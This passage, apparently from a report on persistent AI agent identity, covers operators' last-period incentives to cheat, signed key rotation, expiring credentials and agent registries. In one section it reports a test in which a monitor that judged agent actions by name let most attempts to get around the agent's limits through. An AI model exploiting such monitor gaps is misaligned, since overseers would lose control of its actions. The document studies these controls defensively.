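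The shared record also deters cheating with all 100 agents at once, as long as the operator expects to stay in business. The operator would gain 5,000 and risk 9,000. If customers had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each theft, the chance that they noticed at least one would be 63 per cent, and the expected loss would still be about 5,700. In its own last period, however, the operator has no future business to lose, so unless it can sell the agents, it gains 5,000 by cheating with all of them.

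Inheritance therefore makes last periods rarer but larger. Suppose the operator replaces each of its 100 agents nine times before it closes, so it runs 1,000 agents in all. If every replacement started with a blank record and nobody could sell the old records, there would be 1,000 last periods, each with a temptation of 50. With inheritance there is only one last period, with a temptation of 5,000. The total temptation falls from 50,000 to 5,000, but it all comes at once, and every customer is exposed to the same decision.

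When an **operator closes**, its incentive to protect its names depends on who gets the money from selling them. A solvent operator that can sell the 100 names for 10,000 next period has 9,000 at stake and will protect them. If the operator is bankrupt, the money goes to its creditors, and the managers' share may be close to zero even though the names are still valuable. The managers then have the same reason to cheat as if no buyer existed.

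A **developer being sold** does not hold the shops' money, but it might skip safety tests on the next model or accept payments from a courier to make the model favour it. The owners will receive the sale price, so they have a good reason to prevent this if the buyer is likely to find out before paying, but an engineer with 1 per cent of the shares has little reason to. The price may also give little protection if the buyer wants only the developer's customers and plans to move them to its own model, because it is then not paying for the old model's reputation.

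A **registry operator losing its business** could sell its records if the registry's rules let it reassign them. A thief would pay up to 60 for ParcelDesk's record, so 100 such records could bring in 6,000. If the registry earns a fee of 1 per agent in each period, its future fees are worth only 900. The fee would have to be about 6.7 per agent, two-thirds of what ParcelDesk earns, for those future fees to be worth more than the sale. A registry with low fees can therefore gain by selling records long before its last period, and its customers need some protection other than its concern for its reputation.

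### Unknown end dates, company sales and deposits

Companies, unlike AI models, rarely have a published retirement date, which prevents backward induction. But the operator usually knows it is closing before its customers do. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in each period that ParcelDesk's operator secretly learns that this period is its last, and steals 60. The average loss to the shops is 1.2 per period, and they will keep using ParcelDesk if it is worth more than that to them. Even then, the operator will still steal in its last period. If it controls 100 agents, there is the same 2 per cent chance in each period that all of them reach their last period together.

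Filipovich finds that even an economy with no end can have an equilibrium in which nobody ever trades names. If no one has traded names before, customers can tell that any name older than its owner's career was bought, and they ignore the part of the record that the owner did not earn.

Selling the whole company is more promising because the staff, tools and contracts behind its record move with it, so the record is a better guide to future performance. Bar-Isaac's senior partner, for example, sells to a junior already working in the firm. American law, as Marvel and Ye describe it, bans the sale of a trademark without the business behind it, while the international TRIPS agreement on intellectual property lets owners sell the mark alone.

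However, selling a software company does not guarantee what its customers will get. The buyer can replace ParcelDesk's model the next day, and the seller can keep a copy of ParcelDesk's files. The sale also moves the last period to the buyer, who will later need a buyer too. And it helps only if the people who decide how the agent behaves receive enough of the price.

A deposit can keep an operator honest in its last period without a buyer for its name. Suppose ParcelDesk's operator has to leave money with a third party, which returns it one period after the last job if no shop has complained. A deposit of 55.6 is enough, for the same reason that a sale price of 55.6 is. Unlike the lost sale price of a ruined name, a forfeited deposit can also compensate the shops.

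The deposit is expensive if it earns no interest. At ParcelDesk's discount factor, locking up 55.6 costs it 5.6 per period, more than half of the 10 it earns. Before the last period, the deposit does not make cheating any less attractive. Cheating would forfeit a deposit worth 50 today and future business now worth only 40, so the total loss is still 90.

Gatta and colleagues find the same turning point. A deposit reduces every agent's temptation to cheat when the cost of locking up money is lower than the rate at which the operator discounts the future. When that cost is higher, a larger deposit can increase the temptation for agents with a lot of business, although it does not turn any honest agent into a cheat within the limits of their model. Deposits also lead honest agents to spend less on quality, because extra business is worth less to them. Paying interest on the deposit reduces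 these problems.

Someone also has to hold the deposits, which come to about 5,560 for 100 agents, and a holder that is about to close could keep them. Requiring two of three independent holders to approve any payment would help, because a holder in its own last period could not take the money without another's agreement.

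## Protocols: signed key rotation and proof of succession

People will pay for a name like ParcelDesk only if shops can check who holds it now. Software proves this with a chain of signed statements in which each key authorises its replacement, a process engineers call key rotation.

### A chain of three keys

The chain relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a fixed calculation produces from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can practically make a second file with the same hash.

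Suppose ParcelDesk uses three signing keys in turn, K1, K2 and K3.

1. The operator writes statement 1, "ParcelDesk's key is K1", and signs it with K1. The hash of this statement becomes ParcelDesk's permanent identifier.
2. A year later, the operator writes statement 2, "K2 replaces K1", adds the hash of statement 1 and signs with K1.
3. After another year, the operator writes statement 3, "K3 replaces K2", adds the hash of statement 2 and signs with K2.

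A shop that last used ParcelDesk in its first year now receives a booking confirmation signed with K3. It downloads the three statements and checks that the hash of statement 1 matches the identifier it already knows. It then checks K1's signature on statement 2, K2's signature on statement 3 and K3's signature on the confirmation. The identifier hasn't changed, so the old ratings filed under it still belong to ParcelDesk.

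Some methods let the identifier itself change. *The did:webvh DID Method*, from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes identifiers that can move to a new web address, and change their text to match, while keeping a verifiable link to the old identifier.

### Theft and forks

Suppose a thief copies K2 shortly before the operator writes statement 3. The thief writes a rival statement, "T replaces K2", adds the hash of statement 2 and signs with K2. Both versions pass every check, so the chain has forked. A shop that sees only the thief's version will treat the thief as ParcelDesk, credit it with several thousand good bookings, and reject the real operator's messages as forgeries.

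Old keys are also dangerous, because someone who finds K1 years later can write a rival statement 2 and build a false history on it. A shop with a copy of the genuine statement 2 would notice, but a new customer might not.

The operator can also create a fork on purpose by selling ParcelDesk twice and signing a different statement for each buyer. Signatures alone cannot settle any of these cases, so each design needs a rule for choosing which branch to accept.

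### Committing to the next key in advance

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) separates the power to sign messages from the power to replace keys. Under Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026), every rotation statement names the current key and contains the hash of the next one. The operator keeps the next key secret and unused until the following rotation.

In the example, statement 1 would name K1 and contain the hash of K2. A thief with K1 can sign false booking confirmations but cannot replace the key, because shops accept statement 2 only if it is signed with K2. The operator recovers by publishing statement 2, which reveals K2, ends K1's authority and contains the hash of K3.

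This protection fails if the thief gets K2 and publishes first. Anyone who has accepted one rotation rejects any conflicting one that arrives later, and an ordinary rotation cannot override another. The thief may then, in the specification's words, "effectively and irreversibly capture control of the identifier". KERI operators can appoint witnesses, which are servers that sign receipts for each statement, but these don't help here because the thief's rotation can replace them. Having several next keys and requiring signatures from, say, two of three does help.

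Keeping the first version seen works better against thieves who hold old keys. A genuine statement spreads within seconds, so a rival statement that appears years later conflicts with existing copies. Trust over IP advises against trusting an identifier with two conflicting histories unless its holder can resolve the conflict. This also discourages holders from selling a name twice.

An identifier can also have a parent, which must approve each of the identifier's rotations in the parent's own log. If a company were ParcelDesk's parent, a thief with K2 would also need the company's approval to rotate ParcelDesk's keys. If the thief obtained that approval by trickery, the company and ParcelDesk's operator could together override the false rotation, but only until the company approved a further rotation built on it.

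Separating the power to sign from the power to rotate keys is useful even when no key is stolen. A hosting company can hold K1 and sign bookings while the operator holds K2, so the operator can move ParcelDesk to another host without the old host's cooperation. The lineage controller is whoever holds the next key. If the departing engineer in the earlier example had only the signing key, the engineer could misuse ParcelDesk for a while but could not transfer control of it.

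When an operator recovers from a key theft, the rotation can also strike out entries that the old key added to the identifier's log since the previous rotation. People who first read the log afterwards do not see those entries, so an operator could sign something dishonest, rotate the key and blame a thief. Under Trust over IP's rule, the operator remains responsible for whatever its keys signed, even after a theft. The rule is hard on honest victims, but it means operators gain nothing by inventing a theft, as long as somebody keeps the original entries.

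### Ranked keys and a 72-hour window

A different design, did:plc, which nearly all accounts on the social network Bluesky use, lets an owner undo a theft. Under PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), each identifier has one to five rotation keys, ranked by authority, and any of them can sign a change. For the next 72 hours, a higher-ranked key can cancel the change by signing a new statement that points back to the last genuine one.

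Suppose ParcelDesk's operator keeps the top key, R1, offline and gives the lower key, R2, to its hosting company. At noon on Monday, a thief who has stolen R2 replaces both keys with new ones. The operator has until noon on Thursday to cancel the change with R1. R1 still works for this, even though the thief removed it, because the operator's statement has to be valid under the key list in the last genuine statement. If the operator misses the deadline, the thief keeps the name. A thief who had stolen R1 would keep the name from the start, since no higher key could cancel the change.

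Owners who never register a key of their own need help from others to recover an account. According to AT Protocol's *account recovery* guide, they may still get it from their hosting provider, or from the directory during the 72 hours. The guide warns that owners who do register a key must still trust the provider.

The directory is a central server that checks each statement, puts it in order and records the time. It cannot forge a change, because it has no rotation keys, but PLC Directory says the server could refuse valid statements, withhold information or show people the wrong side of a fork. atprotocol.dev's *PLC for You and Me* (2024), a slide deck by a Bluesky engineer, adds that it could record false timestamps. These matter because the 72 hours are measured by the directory's clock. If the directory delayed the operator's cancellation from Wednesday to Friday, the thief's change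 would stand.

A public log limits this power because anyone can download every statement, including cancelled ones, and follow new ones as they arrive. An independent copy would therefore reveal a later deletion. It would not include any statement the directory refused to accept, so the operator would have to publish the refused statement elsewhere and complain.

The directory operator therefore cannot choose just any successor, but it can sometimes choose between two. Bluesky originally ran the directory itself, but in *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025) it backed a move to an independent Swiss association. The association was founded in March 2026, according to a conference report, *ATmosphereConf 2026* (astral100, 2026). Notes from an April session, FediForum's *AT Protocol* (2026), describe the association as taking over the directory,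 with one of its five board members from Bluesky. This ends one company's control of the directory, though the association could in principle abuse it in the same ways.

### Signatures from several people

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, requires several key holders to approve a key change. A root file lists the trusted keys and the number of signatures needed. Each new root file needs enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file must carry at least two signatures from old keys and three from new keys. Software that has missed several root files downloads each in turn and checks it against the one before.

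Suppose three people each hold one of ParcelDesk's keys and any two must sign. A thief or departing engineer with only one key cannot take over the name or give it away. If a key is stolen, the other two holders can replace it in an ordinary rotation. A fork would also expose at least one holder. Any two pairs chosen from three people share a member, so that person's key must have signed both versions.

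If the thief steals two of the three keys, nobody can override the resulting rotation within the framework. The owners have to reach their users some other way, and the specification calls safe recovery from such a theft "nearly impossible".

A thief who controls only the download server can hide new root files, so customers keep trusting old keys. Root files expire, which limits how long this can last. The first root file has to reach customers by a trusted route, just as a shop must learn ParcelDesk's correct identifier before it can check anything else.

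| Design | Who can replace the key | Who can override a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| KERI | The holder of the next key | Nobody, unless the identifier has a parent. The parent and the agent's operator can then override it together, until the parent approves a further rotation |
| did:plc | The holder of any ranked rotation key | The holder of a higher-ranked key, within 72 hours |
| The Update Framework | Enough old key holders, together with enough new ones | Nobody within the framework |

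### When the model or host changes

A valid key chain shows who may speak for ParcelDesk, but not whether the software now using the key has ParcelDesk's memory, code or limits. Zhao and Zhao treat the model and host as replaceable and set out six conditions for a successor to count as the same agent.

- **Identity:** The stored description of the agent and its lineage stay the same, unless someone with authority approves a change.
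- **Memory:** The successor continues from the old memory and unfinished work. ParcelDesk still knows which parcels are waiting for collection.
- **Code:** The prompts, tools and program are the same version, unless someone has separately approved an update.
- **Authority:** Only one running copy may act as the agent.
- **Capabilities:** Any tools that the new host lacks or adds are visible, and do not count as a change of identity.
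- **Self-description:** The name of the new model or host does not replace the agent's own.

The move has six steps. The operator stops the old copy and locks it out, saves its state, and checks the saved files against what the new host supports. The operator then connects the new host to its model and accounts, loads the saved state, and tests the result before resuming work. The lock relies on a number that rises with each handover. The software refuses actions from any copy with an old number.

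Zhao and Zhao tested this on an agent already in use. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, then moved its chats from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, code version and 22 past task numbers survived. In a separate supervised study, they created new test agents and moved each from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt. When the researchers killed a worker program partway through a task, its replacement finished the job, and the system rejected a late reply addressed to the dead worker.

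The tasks were small arithmetic problems, chosen so that any lost memory would show. The tests are evidence that files and authority can survive a move, but not that the agent behaves the same afterwards, which the paper does not claim. The lock also works only on copies that comply with it. If ParcelDesk's old host kept a copy of the agent and the password to a courier account, the courier would keep accepting the copy's bookings until someone changed the password.

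*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) instead defines continuity by behaviour, so an agent remains the same if the probabilities of its responses to given inputs change by less than a set amount. This definition suits a shop that wants to predict service, but it cannot show who has the right to the agent's name, because a thief's exact copy would also meet it.

*Governable Individuals*, which is mainly about robots that keep learning, ties an agent's identity to a written contract. The contract sets out the agent's purpose, what it must not do, its authority and capabilities, and who may update it. The contract's hash is the agent's public identity. The agent may learn freely within the contract. Giving it wider authority, a new body or a new model supplier requires the operator's signature, changes the hash and is recorded in a public log.

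ParcelDesk's contract might allow it to spend shops' money only on courier bookings. Adding a tool that reads tracking pages would then need no signature, but adding one that sends money elsewhere would. A monitor outside the model enforces the limit by checking the effect of each action. In the paper's tests, a monitor that judged actions by name wrongly allowed 75 per cent of 32 attempts to get around such limits, while one that traced what each action touched allowed none. The tests covered only a restricted set of actions, and the paper describes reliable checking of unrestricted actions as unsolved.

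The log would let shops see when an operator changes model supplier, which they usually can't see. It would not reveal when a supplier quietly swaps the model behind an unchanged name, and behavioural tests may not reveal it either. In the paper's test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from rival companies, gave identical answers to all 24 questions.

The contract also gives shops little protection from an operator in its own last period, because the operator can sign anything. The paper leaves open who should govern the operator, and warns that operators who have to sign too often may stop reading what they sign.

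Standards bodies are working on related ideas. *Governable Individuals* cites a November 2025 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force in which an agent proves its current state again whenever that state changes. The paper objects that proof of the current state does not establish the single lasting identity that a record needs. A W3C mailing list index, *public-credentials@w3.org from August 2026 by subject* (2026), lists a design review for a public log of events in the life of AI agents' credentials.

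### What a valid chain leaves open

A valid chain of signed key rotations proves that whoever held the previous key authorised the next one. In KERI and The Update Framework, the new key also has to sign, so the chain shows that the new key's holder took part. In did:plc, the old key's signature is enough.

Like a single signature, the chain does not prove that the agent behaves as before. It also does not prove that the handover was willing, because a thief, a blackmailer and the rightful owner all produce the same signature. The 72-hour window in did:plc helps a victim only if they notice in time and still have a higher-ranked key.

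A signed rotation also doesn't prove that the agent has the same owner. Even if the seller rotates to a key the buyer generated instead of handing over the old one, the sale looks like routine maintenance. Suppose 100 agents each rotate their keys four times a year, and five of them are sold that year, each with one extra rotation. Only 5 of the 405 rotations, about 1.2 per cent, are sales. Shops that distrusted every new key would mostly penalize operators who were following good security practice.

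Key chains meet the condition in Tadelis's theory of name trading that customers keep seeing a name's record but don't see its sale. Strong protection against theft can even help the seller, because buyers will pay more for a name that the seller can't take back. With KERI, the seller loses control of the identifier once it has signed a rotation committing to the buyer's next key. With did:plc, a seller who signs the transfer with R2 and secretly keeps R1 can cancel it within 72 hours, after the buyer has paid. A buyer who put the chance of this at one half would offer about 50 for a name worth 100, less than the 55.6 needed to keep the seller honest in its last period. The buyer can prevent this by requiring that R1 sign the transfer.

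These precautions work the same way whatever the buyer intends to do with the name. A thief who pays 60 for ParcelDesk to rob its customers still receives a chain in which every signature back to K1 is genuine.

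## Protocols: expiring credentials as repeated probation

A key chain cannot keep out a dishonest buyer, but an expiring credential lets someone other than the key holder refuse to renew it. If ParcelDesk needs a new certificate from the couriers' association every few months, the association can review its recent conduct before issuing one, so each certificate acts as a period of probation. This works only if the issuer checks conduct at renewal, and the best-known systems of short-lived credentials don't.

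### Dates, revocation and renewal

Under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a credential with no start or end date is valid indefinitely. Expiry is easy to enforce because the shop's software only has to compare the end date with the current time.

An issuer can also revoke a credential early or suspend it temporarily, provided the credential links to a status list that the issuer publishes. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) describes such a list as a string of ones and zeros. ParcelDesk's certificate might have position 94,567, and a 1 there would mean that the association has revoked it. The shop downloads the whole list, so the association doesn't learn which agent the shop is checking. W3C forbids schemes that contact the issuer about a particular holder at every use. The association therefore can't use these checks to monitor ParcelDesk, and needs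 complaints from shops or ratings from a registry to judge its conduct.

For renewal, the issuer can include a link to a refresh service, which the holder, the shop or both may use. A shop with access could fetch ParcelDesk's latest certificate itself, or learn that there isn't one. W3C warns that this can take control and consent away from the holder. That objection is serious when the holder is a person proving their age, but much less so when it is a business asking for money.

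### Lifetimes in late 2026

A web certificate is a credential that ties a website's name to a key, and browsers check it on each secure connection. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for these certificates. In the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers and all four browser makers that voted supported cutting the maximum lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47. Five issuers abstained and none voted against.

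Programs inside a company's own systems often have much shorter-lived credentials. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for giving such programs identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a token, a smaller credential that a program attaches to its requests.

| Credential | Lifetime in December 2026 | Planned change |
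|---|---|---|
| Public web certificate | At most 200 days | 100 days from 15 March 2027, 47 days from 15 March 2029 |
| Let's Encrypt, default | 90 days | 64 days from 10 February 2027, 45 days from 16 February 2028 |
| Let's Encrypt, optional | 45 days or 6 days | None announced |
| SPIRE certificate | 1 hour by default | None announced |
| SPIRE token | 5 minutes by default | None announced |

The dates for public certificates follow the schedule published by DigiCert, a large issuer. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, gives its own schedule in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* and *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

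The CA/Browser Forum gives two main reasons for shorter certificate lifetimes. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and it becomes less accurate as the facts change. Revocation is also unreliable, whereas a certificate expires even if the issuer does nothing. Issuers fail to revoke some bad certificates and often miss the deadline for revoking others, which is sometimes only 24 hours.

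Expiry also limits how long a dishonest holder can continue after being caught, provided the issuer refuses to renew the certificate. If someone catches the holder at a random point in the certificate's life and nobody revokes it, the holder can keep using it for half its lifetime on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 24 days for a 47-day one and half an hour for SPIRE's default.

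### What the issuer checks at renewal

Issuers can renew automatically, renew only if the holder's record is good, or not renew at all.

Automatic renewal is normal for short-lived credentials. A website's software proves to Let's Encrypt that it controls the domain name and receives a new certificate. According to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*, the server keeps replacing a machine's identity for as long as the machine stays connected. The W3C Credentials Community Group, which drafts proposals for possible standards, gives the example of a university renewing a degree certificate. The university's server asks the holder to prove control of an identifier and show the old certificate, then issues a new one valid for another ten years. The exchange doesn't cover conduct, although the university could consult its own files before answering. The group's draft also describes a manual version, in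 which the issuer sends the holder to a website. A review would fit more naturally there.

Automatic renewal protects against some thieves, because someone who copies a website's certificate and key but can't prove control of the domain loses the use of them at expiry. It doesn't stop a dishonest operator, who still controls everything the issuer checks. A SPIRE administrator can stop renewing a program's identity, but ParcelDesk's operator would probably also be its SPIRE administrator.

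Of these rules, only renewal that depends on the record works as probation, because the operator can then lose future business by cheating. If nobody will renew a credential, everyone knows in advance when it ends, and the operator has no renewal to lose by cheating before then.

### Why a refusal has to hurt

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study this kind of penalty in markets where customers can't go to court. They assume that a cheated customer can only stop buying and warn everyone else. A firm whose price only just covers its costs has no profits to lose, so it always cheats. A firm will be honest only if its price is far enough above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. At an interest rate of r, the profit from one period of cheating has to be less than (1 + r)/r times the profit from one honest period.

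For ParcelDesk, a discount factor of 0.9 means an interest rate of about 11 per cent, so the multiple is 10. Cheating brings in six times as much as an honest period, and ParcelDesk stays honest. If competition from other credentialed agents pushed its honest earnings down to 5 while it could still steal 60, the ratio would be 12, and it would steal even if the association were certain to refuse renewal. So a credential that every agent can get may be worth too little for the threat of losing it to deter theft.

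Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm cannot return to the same industry under a new name. The association would therefore have to refuse the operator, not just the identifier "ParcelDesk". *Incentive effects of terminations* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1983) applies the same idea to loans and jobs. A bank that lends again only to borrowers who repay gives them a reason to avoid reckless projects. This incentive is weaker if another bank will lend to them the next day.

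MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) describe job contracts of this type, in which an employer pays an agreed wage while past work is satisfactory and dismisses the worker if it isn't. They report Shapiro and Stiglitz's conclusion that such contracts necessarily leave some people unemployed against their will, because dismissal doesn't deter a worker who can immediately get an identical job. For the same reason, ParcelDesk's operator has to go without a credential for some time after a refusal. Losing eight periods of business would cost it 51 in today's money, more than the 50 it gains by cheating, but losing seven would cost only 47.

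### How good the review must be

Suppose ParcelDesk can't work without a credential, each credential lasts one period, and a refusal is permanent. The association discovers cheating before the next renewal with probability q, and otherwise never discovers it. Cheating gains 50 and puts 90 at risk, so ParcelDesk has no reason to cheat if 90 × q is at least 50, or q is at least about 0.56.

The association will also refuse some honest agents by mistake. If it refuses one honest agent in 20 at each renewal, q has to be at least 0.86. This is because an honest operator expects a shorter future, so it has less to lose, and it runs some risk of refusal however it behaves. If the association wrongly refuses more than about 7 per cent of honest agents each time, even certain detection isn't enough. Frequent reviews give an issuer more chances to make these mistakes, so a careless monthly review could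 do more harm than a careful yearly one.

Late discovery is less of a problem if the association keeps looking for old thefts. If an old theft has the same chance of coming to light at every later renewal, an 11 per cent chance is enough to deter an operator from stealing once and then behaving. It won't deter an operator that plans to steal in every period until it is caught. If each theft adds its own chance of discovery, deterring that operator takes a chance of about 44 per cent per theft at each renewal.

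If a credential lasts too long, stealing can be profitable even when a perfect review follows. Suppose shops look only at the credential, which lasts two periods, and the association can't revoke it. An operator who steals in both periods takes 60 + 54 = 114, while honest work forever is worth 100, so it will steal even though it is certain to lose the credential afterwards. With a one-period credential it would take only 60, which is less than honest work is worth.

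Very short lifetimes raise a different problem, because few thefts would come to light before the next renewal. A shop might take two weeks to realise that a courier is never going to come, and a one-hour credential would renew 336 times in that period. The association could solve this problem by separating review from renewal. It would keep a list of agents in good standing, update it whenever it upheld a complaint, and have its software check the list at each hourly renewal. ParcelDesk would then lose its credential within an hour of the decision, and shops would not need to check for revocation.

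### When nobody can renew

If the association issued a five-period credential that it would never renew, ParcelDesk's operator would have 50 to gain in period 5 and nothing to lose. Shops would expect this, so by backward induction they would not hire ParcelDesk even in period 1. An operator that took a fresh identity and a new credential every five periods would have four last periods in 20 periods. Klein and Leffler make the same argument about firms with a known closing date.

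Politicians who may not stand again are in a similar position. Timothy Besley and Anne Case's 1995 study, *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared US governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run for another term with governors whom the law barred from running. Taxes and spending were higher and state incomes were lower when a governor could not run again, but only under Democrats. The study is evidence that the prospect of re-election changes what people do in office, but it offers little evidence about honesty, since raising taxes isn't misconduct.

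Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied theft more directly in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011). Brazilian mayors can serve two terms in a row, and from 2003 the federal government audited how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan used the reports on nearly 500 municipalities to estimate how much each mayor had misappropriated. Mayors who could still run again took 27 per cent less than mayors in their final term. Re-elected mayors might be different sorts of people, so Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and still found a gap. The gap was wider where the courts were less likely to punish corruption.

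Final-term mayors therefore took about 37 per cent more. This effect is large, but much smaller than in the ParcelDesk calculation, where the operator goes from never stealing to always stealing. Mayors in their last term still have a party, perhaps a later career in another office, and some fear of prison. An anonymous operator has fewer such reasons to hold back, so its behaviour in the last period would probably be closer to the calculation.

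### Who disciplines the issuer

The association may profit from renewing an agent that cheats. Suppose it has 100 agents and charges each 1 per period. ParcelDesk's future fees are worth 9 to the association, and its future business is worth 81 to its operator after fees. If the operator were caught stealing, it would pay a bribe of up to 81 to keep that business. The association could therefore gain up to 90 by renewing, but it would risk the fees of the other 99 agents, worth 891. A chance of about 10 per cent that shops would find out and stop accepting its credentials is enough to keep it honest. With only ten agents, it would risk 81 to gain 90, and would take the bribe even if discovery were certain. Small issuers are therefore unreliable judges of whether to renew valuable agents.

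Recurring fees also weaken the agent's reason to behave. If the association charges 2 per period to fund a proper review, ParcelDesk's future business is worth only 72, and the necessary q rises from 0.56 to 0.69. The review is worth its price only if it improves detection by more than that increase. At fees above 4.4 per period, even a perfect review wouldn't be enough. A single charge on joining avoids this because it doesn't reduce later earnings, and it also makes starting again under a new name more expensive.

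Web certificates provide the best evidence that somebody can punish an issuer. Browser makers choose which issuers their browsers accept, and they lose no fees by dropping one. In 2017, Google concluded that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had not properly supervised how its certificates were issued, and announced that Chrome would stop trusting them in stages. That August, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake of about 30 per cent in the buyer. Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates from October 2018.

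In June 2024, Google announced a similar step against Entrust, another long-established issuer, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome stopped accepting newly issued Entrust certificates that November. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, took similar action. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another issuer, Sectigo, in 2025.

So an issuer can lose its place in the market without a court being involved. The punishment was softened for the owners because both companies could still sell their customer bases. It was also slow, because Entrust's existing certificates kept working in Chrome until they expired, which could take 398 days. With a 47-day limit, the same decision would take full effect within seven weeks, so short lifetimes make it easier to discipline issuers as well as holders.

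Agents' customers may find it harder than browser makers do to discipline an issuer. A handful of browser makers can shut an issuer out of most of the web, while a single shop that rejects the association's credentials hardly affects it. A large marketplace or payment company might have enough influence, but it would also need to be able to see the association's mistakes. Public logs list nearly all web certificates, so outsiders can find one that an issuer should never have signed. A credential that the association renewed for a known thief looks the same as any other, unless the complaints against the thief are public too.

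## Agent registries: rules for versions and transfers, and what usage data show

ERC-8004, the registry for agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, lets anyone read the ratings an agent has received, including complaints, and the agent's owner cannot delete them. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, the identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks. The standard was still a draft in September, and its designers had withdrawn the validation registry for rework.

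### How ERC-8004 handles owners, wallets and ratings

An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and mentioned tradeable ownership only as a possible future direction. A later draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals, which publishes proposed standards, made each agent a token that its owner can sell.

Suppose ParcelDesk is agent 812 on Base, one of the networks that run ERC-8004. The owner of token 812 can sell it or change the link to ParcelDesk's description file, which gives the agent's name, services and the web addresses where shops can reach it. The reputation registry files ratings under the number 812, so they stay with the token when it gets a new owner. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) explains that the designers ruled out non-transferable tokens because some transfers are legitimate,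 such as when a company buys an agent along with its history.

The owner also authorises a wallet, the blockchain account with which ParcelDesk signs messages and receives payments. Keeping the wallet separate lets the owner hold the ownership key in safe storage and replace the wallet if its key leaks. Whoever controls the new wallet must sign with it to consent. When the token is transferred, the registry's program clears the wallet so that, in the words of Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, "a new owner must re-verify". The seller's wallet then no longer counts as ParcelDesk's, and the buyer cannot sign as ParcelDesk until they authorise a wallet.

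### ParcelDesk gets a new model, then a new owner

When ParcelDesk's operator switches to a new model in June, nothing in the registry has to change. The draft recommends a version number for each web address in the description file, but in its examples this is the version of the communication protocol, not the model. Shops see the same agent number, owner, wallet and ratings as before.

The operator might choose to mention the new model in the description file. If the file is stored on IPFS, a network in which a file's address comes from its hash, editing it changes its address. The owner then has to record the new link on the blockchain, and the old link stays in the public log. If the file is on an ordinary website, the operator can rewrite it without leaving any trace on the blockchain. Shops can guard against unnoticed changes by saving the hash of a version they trust, as Quicknode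 suggests.

In September, the operator sells token 812. The registry now shows a new owner's address and, for a while, no wallet. A shop can find the date of the sale in the public log, but the sale does not affect the ratings. The registry's summary function can select ratings by reviewer or by tag (a short label that the reviewer adds), but not by date or owner.

Suppose ParcelDesk had 5,000 ratings averaging 95 when its operator sold it, and the buyer's first 500 bookings average 40. The summary function gives a score of 90. To find the buyer's average, a shop has to use the log to work out which ratings came after the sale. Singh advises customers to check for changes of ownership before trusting an agent's history. Shops that do this can discount the old record, so the seller gets less for it. Shops that read only the score don't see the sale, and in Tadelis's theory names keep their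 price when such sales are hidden from customers.

Some sales do not appear in the registry. Under another Ethereum Improvement Proposal, an owner can bind an agent to another token, such as a collectible picture. Whoever buys that token gains control of the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 does not change. The platform Brickken registers agents for its customers and by default owns the agents' tokens itself, so a customer's business could change hands without any transfer on the blockchain.

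Buying token 812 also does not give the buyer ParcelDesk's prompt, memory or model. Under a different standard, ERC-7857, the sale includes them. As Ethernal describes it, an outside service re-encrypts the agent's private data for the new owner and ends the previous owner's access. The agent's old record is then a better guide to its future behaviour, but every sale depends on the outside service, and nothing obvious stops a seller from copying the data beforehand.

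Platforms for agents inside companies also differ on what transfers with an agent. In Microsoft 365, the new owner gets the files that the previous owner uploaded (Microsoft, 2025). On the automation service Zapier, a transferred agent loses its private app connections and knowledge sources, so it may immediately work differently for the new owner.

### Registries that track versions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools. Its official registry lists the servers that provide those tools and records their versions. The registry requires a unique version label for each release, and the publisher cannot change the label or description afterwards. It also requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain behind a server's name. If ParcelDesk's operator published its booking tool there, shops could see versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 in order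 under one name.

The accuracy of this lineage depends on the publisher, which picks the labels and, if the server runs on its own computers, can change the software without publishing a new version. The publisher can name the underlying model in the field for publishers' own data, which Glama (2026) describes, but doesn't have to. The registry hosts descriptions rather than ratings, so a new version has no ratings to inherit.

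Companies can run similar registries for their own staff. In MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases*, each version of a server has a status, such as active, deprecated or deleted. An alias is a label that can be moved from one version to another, so anyone who relies on one has the same problem as a user of OpenAI's "chat-latest". Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026), which adapts ERC-8004 for another blockchain, also gives each agent a status and provides a way to revoke it.

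In A2A, a protocol Google started so that agents can find and message each other, each agent publishes a card describing itself, which its operator can sign to prevent forgery. The card includes a version number, but the operator chooses it and could put a new model behind an old number. A shop also can't use the signature to check last month's card unless somebody kept a copy.

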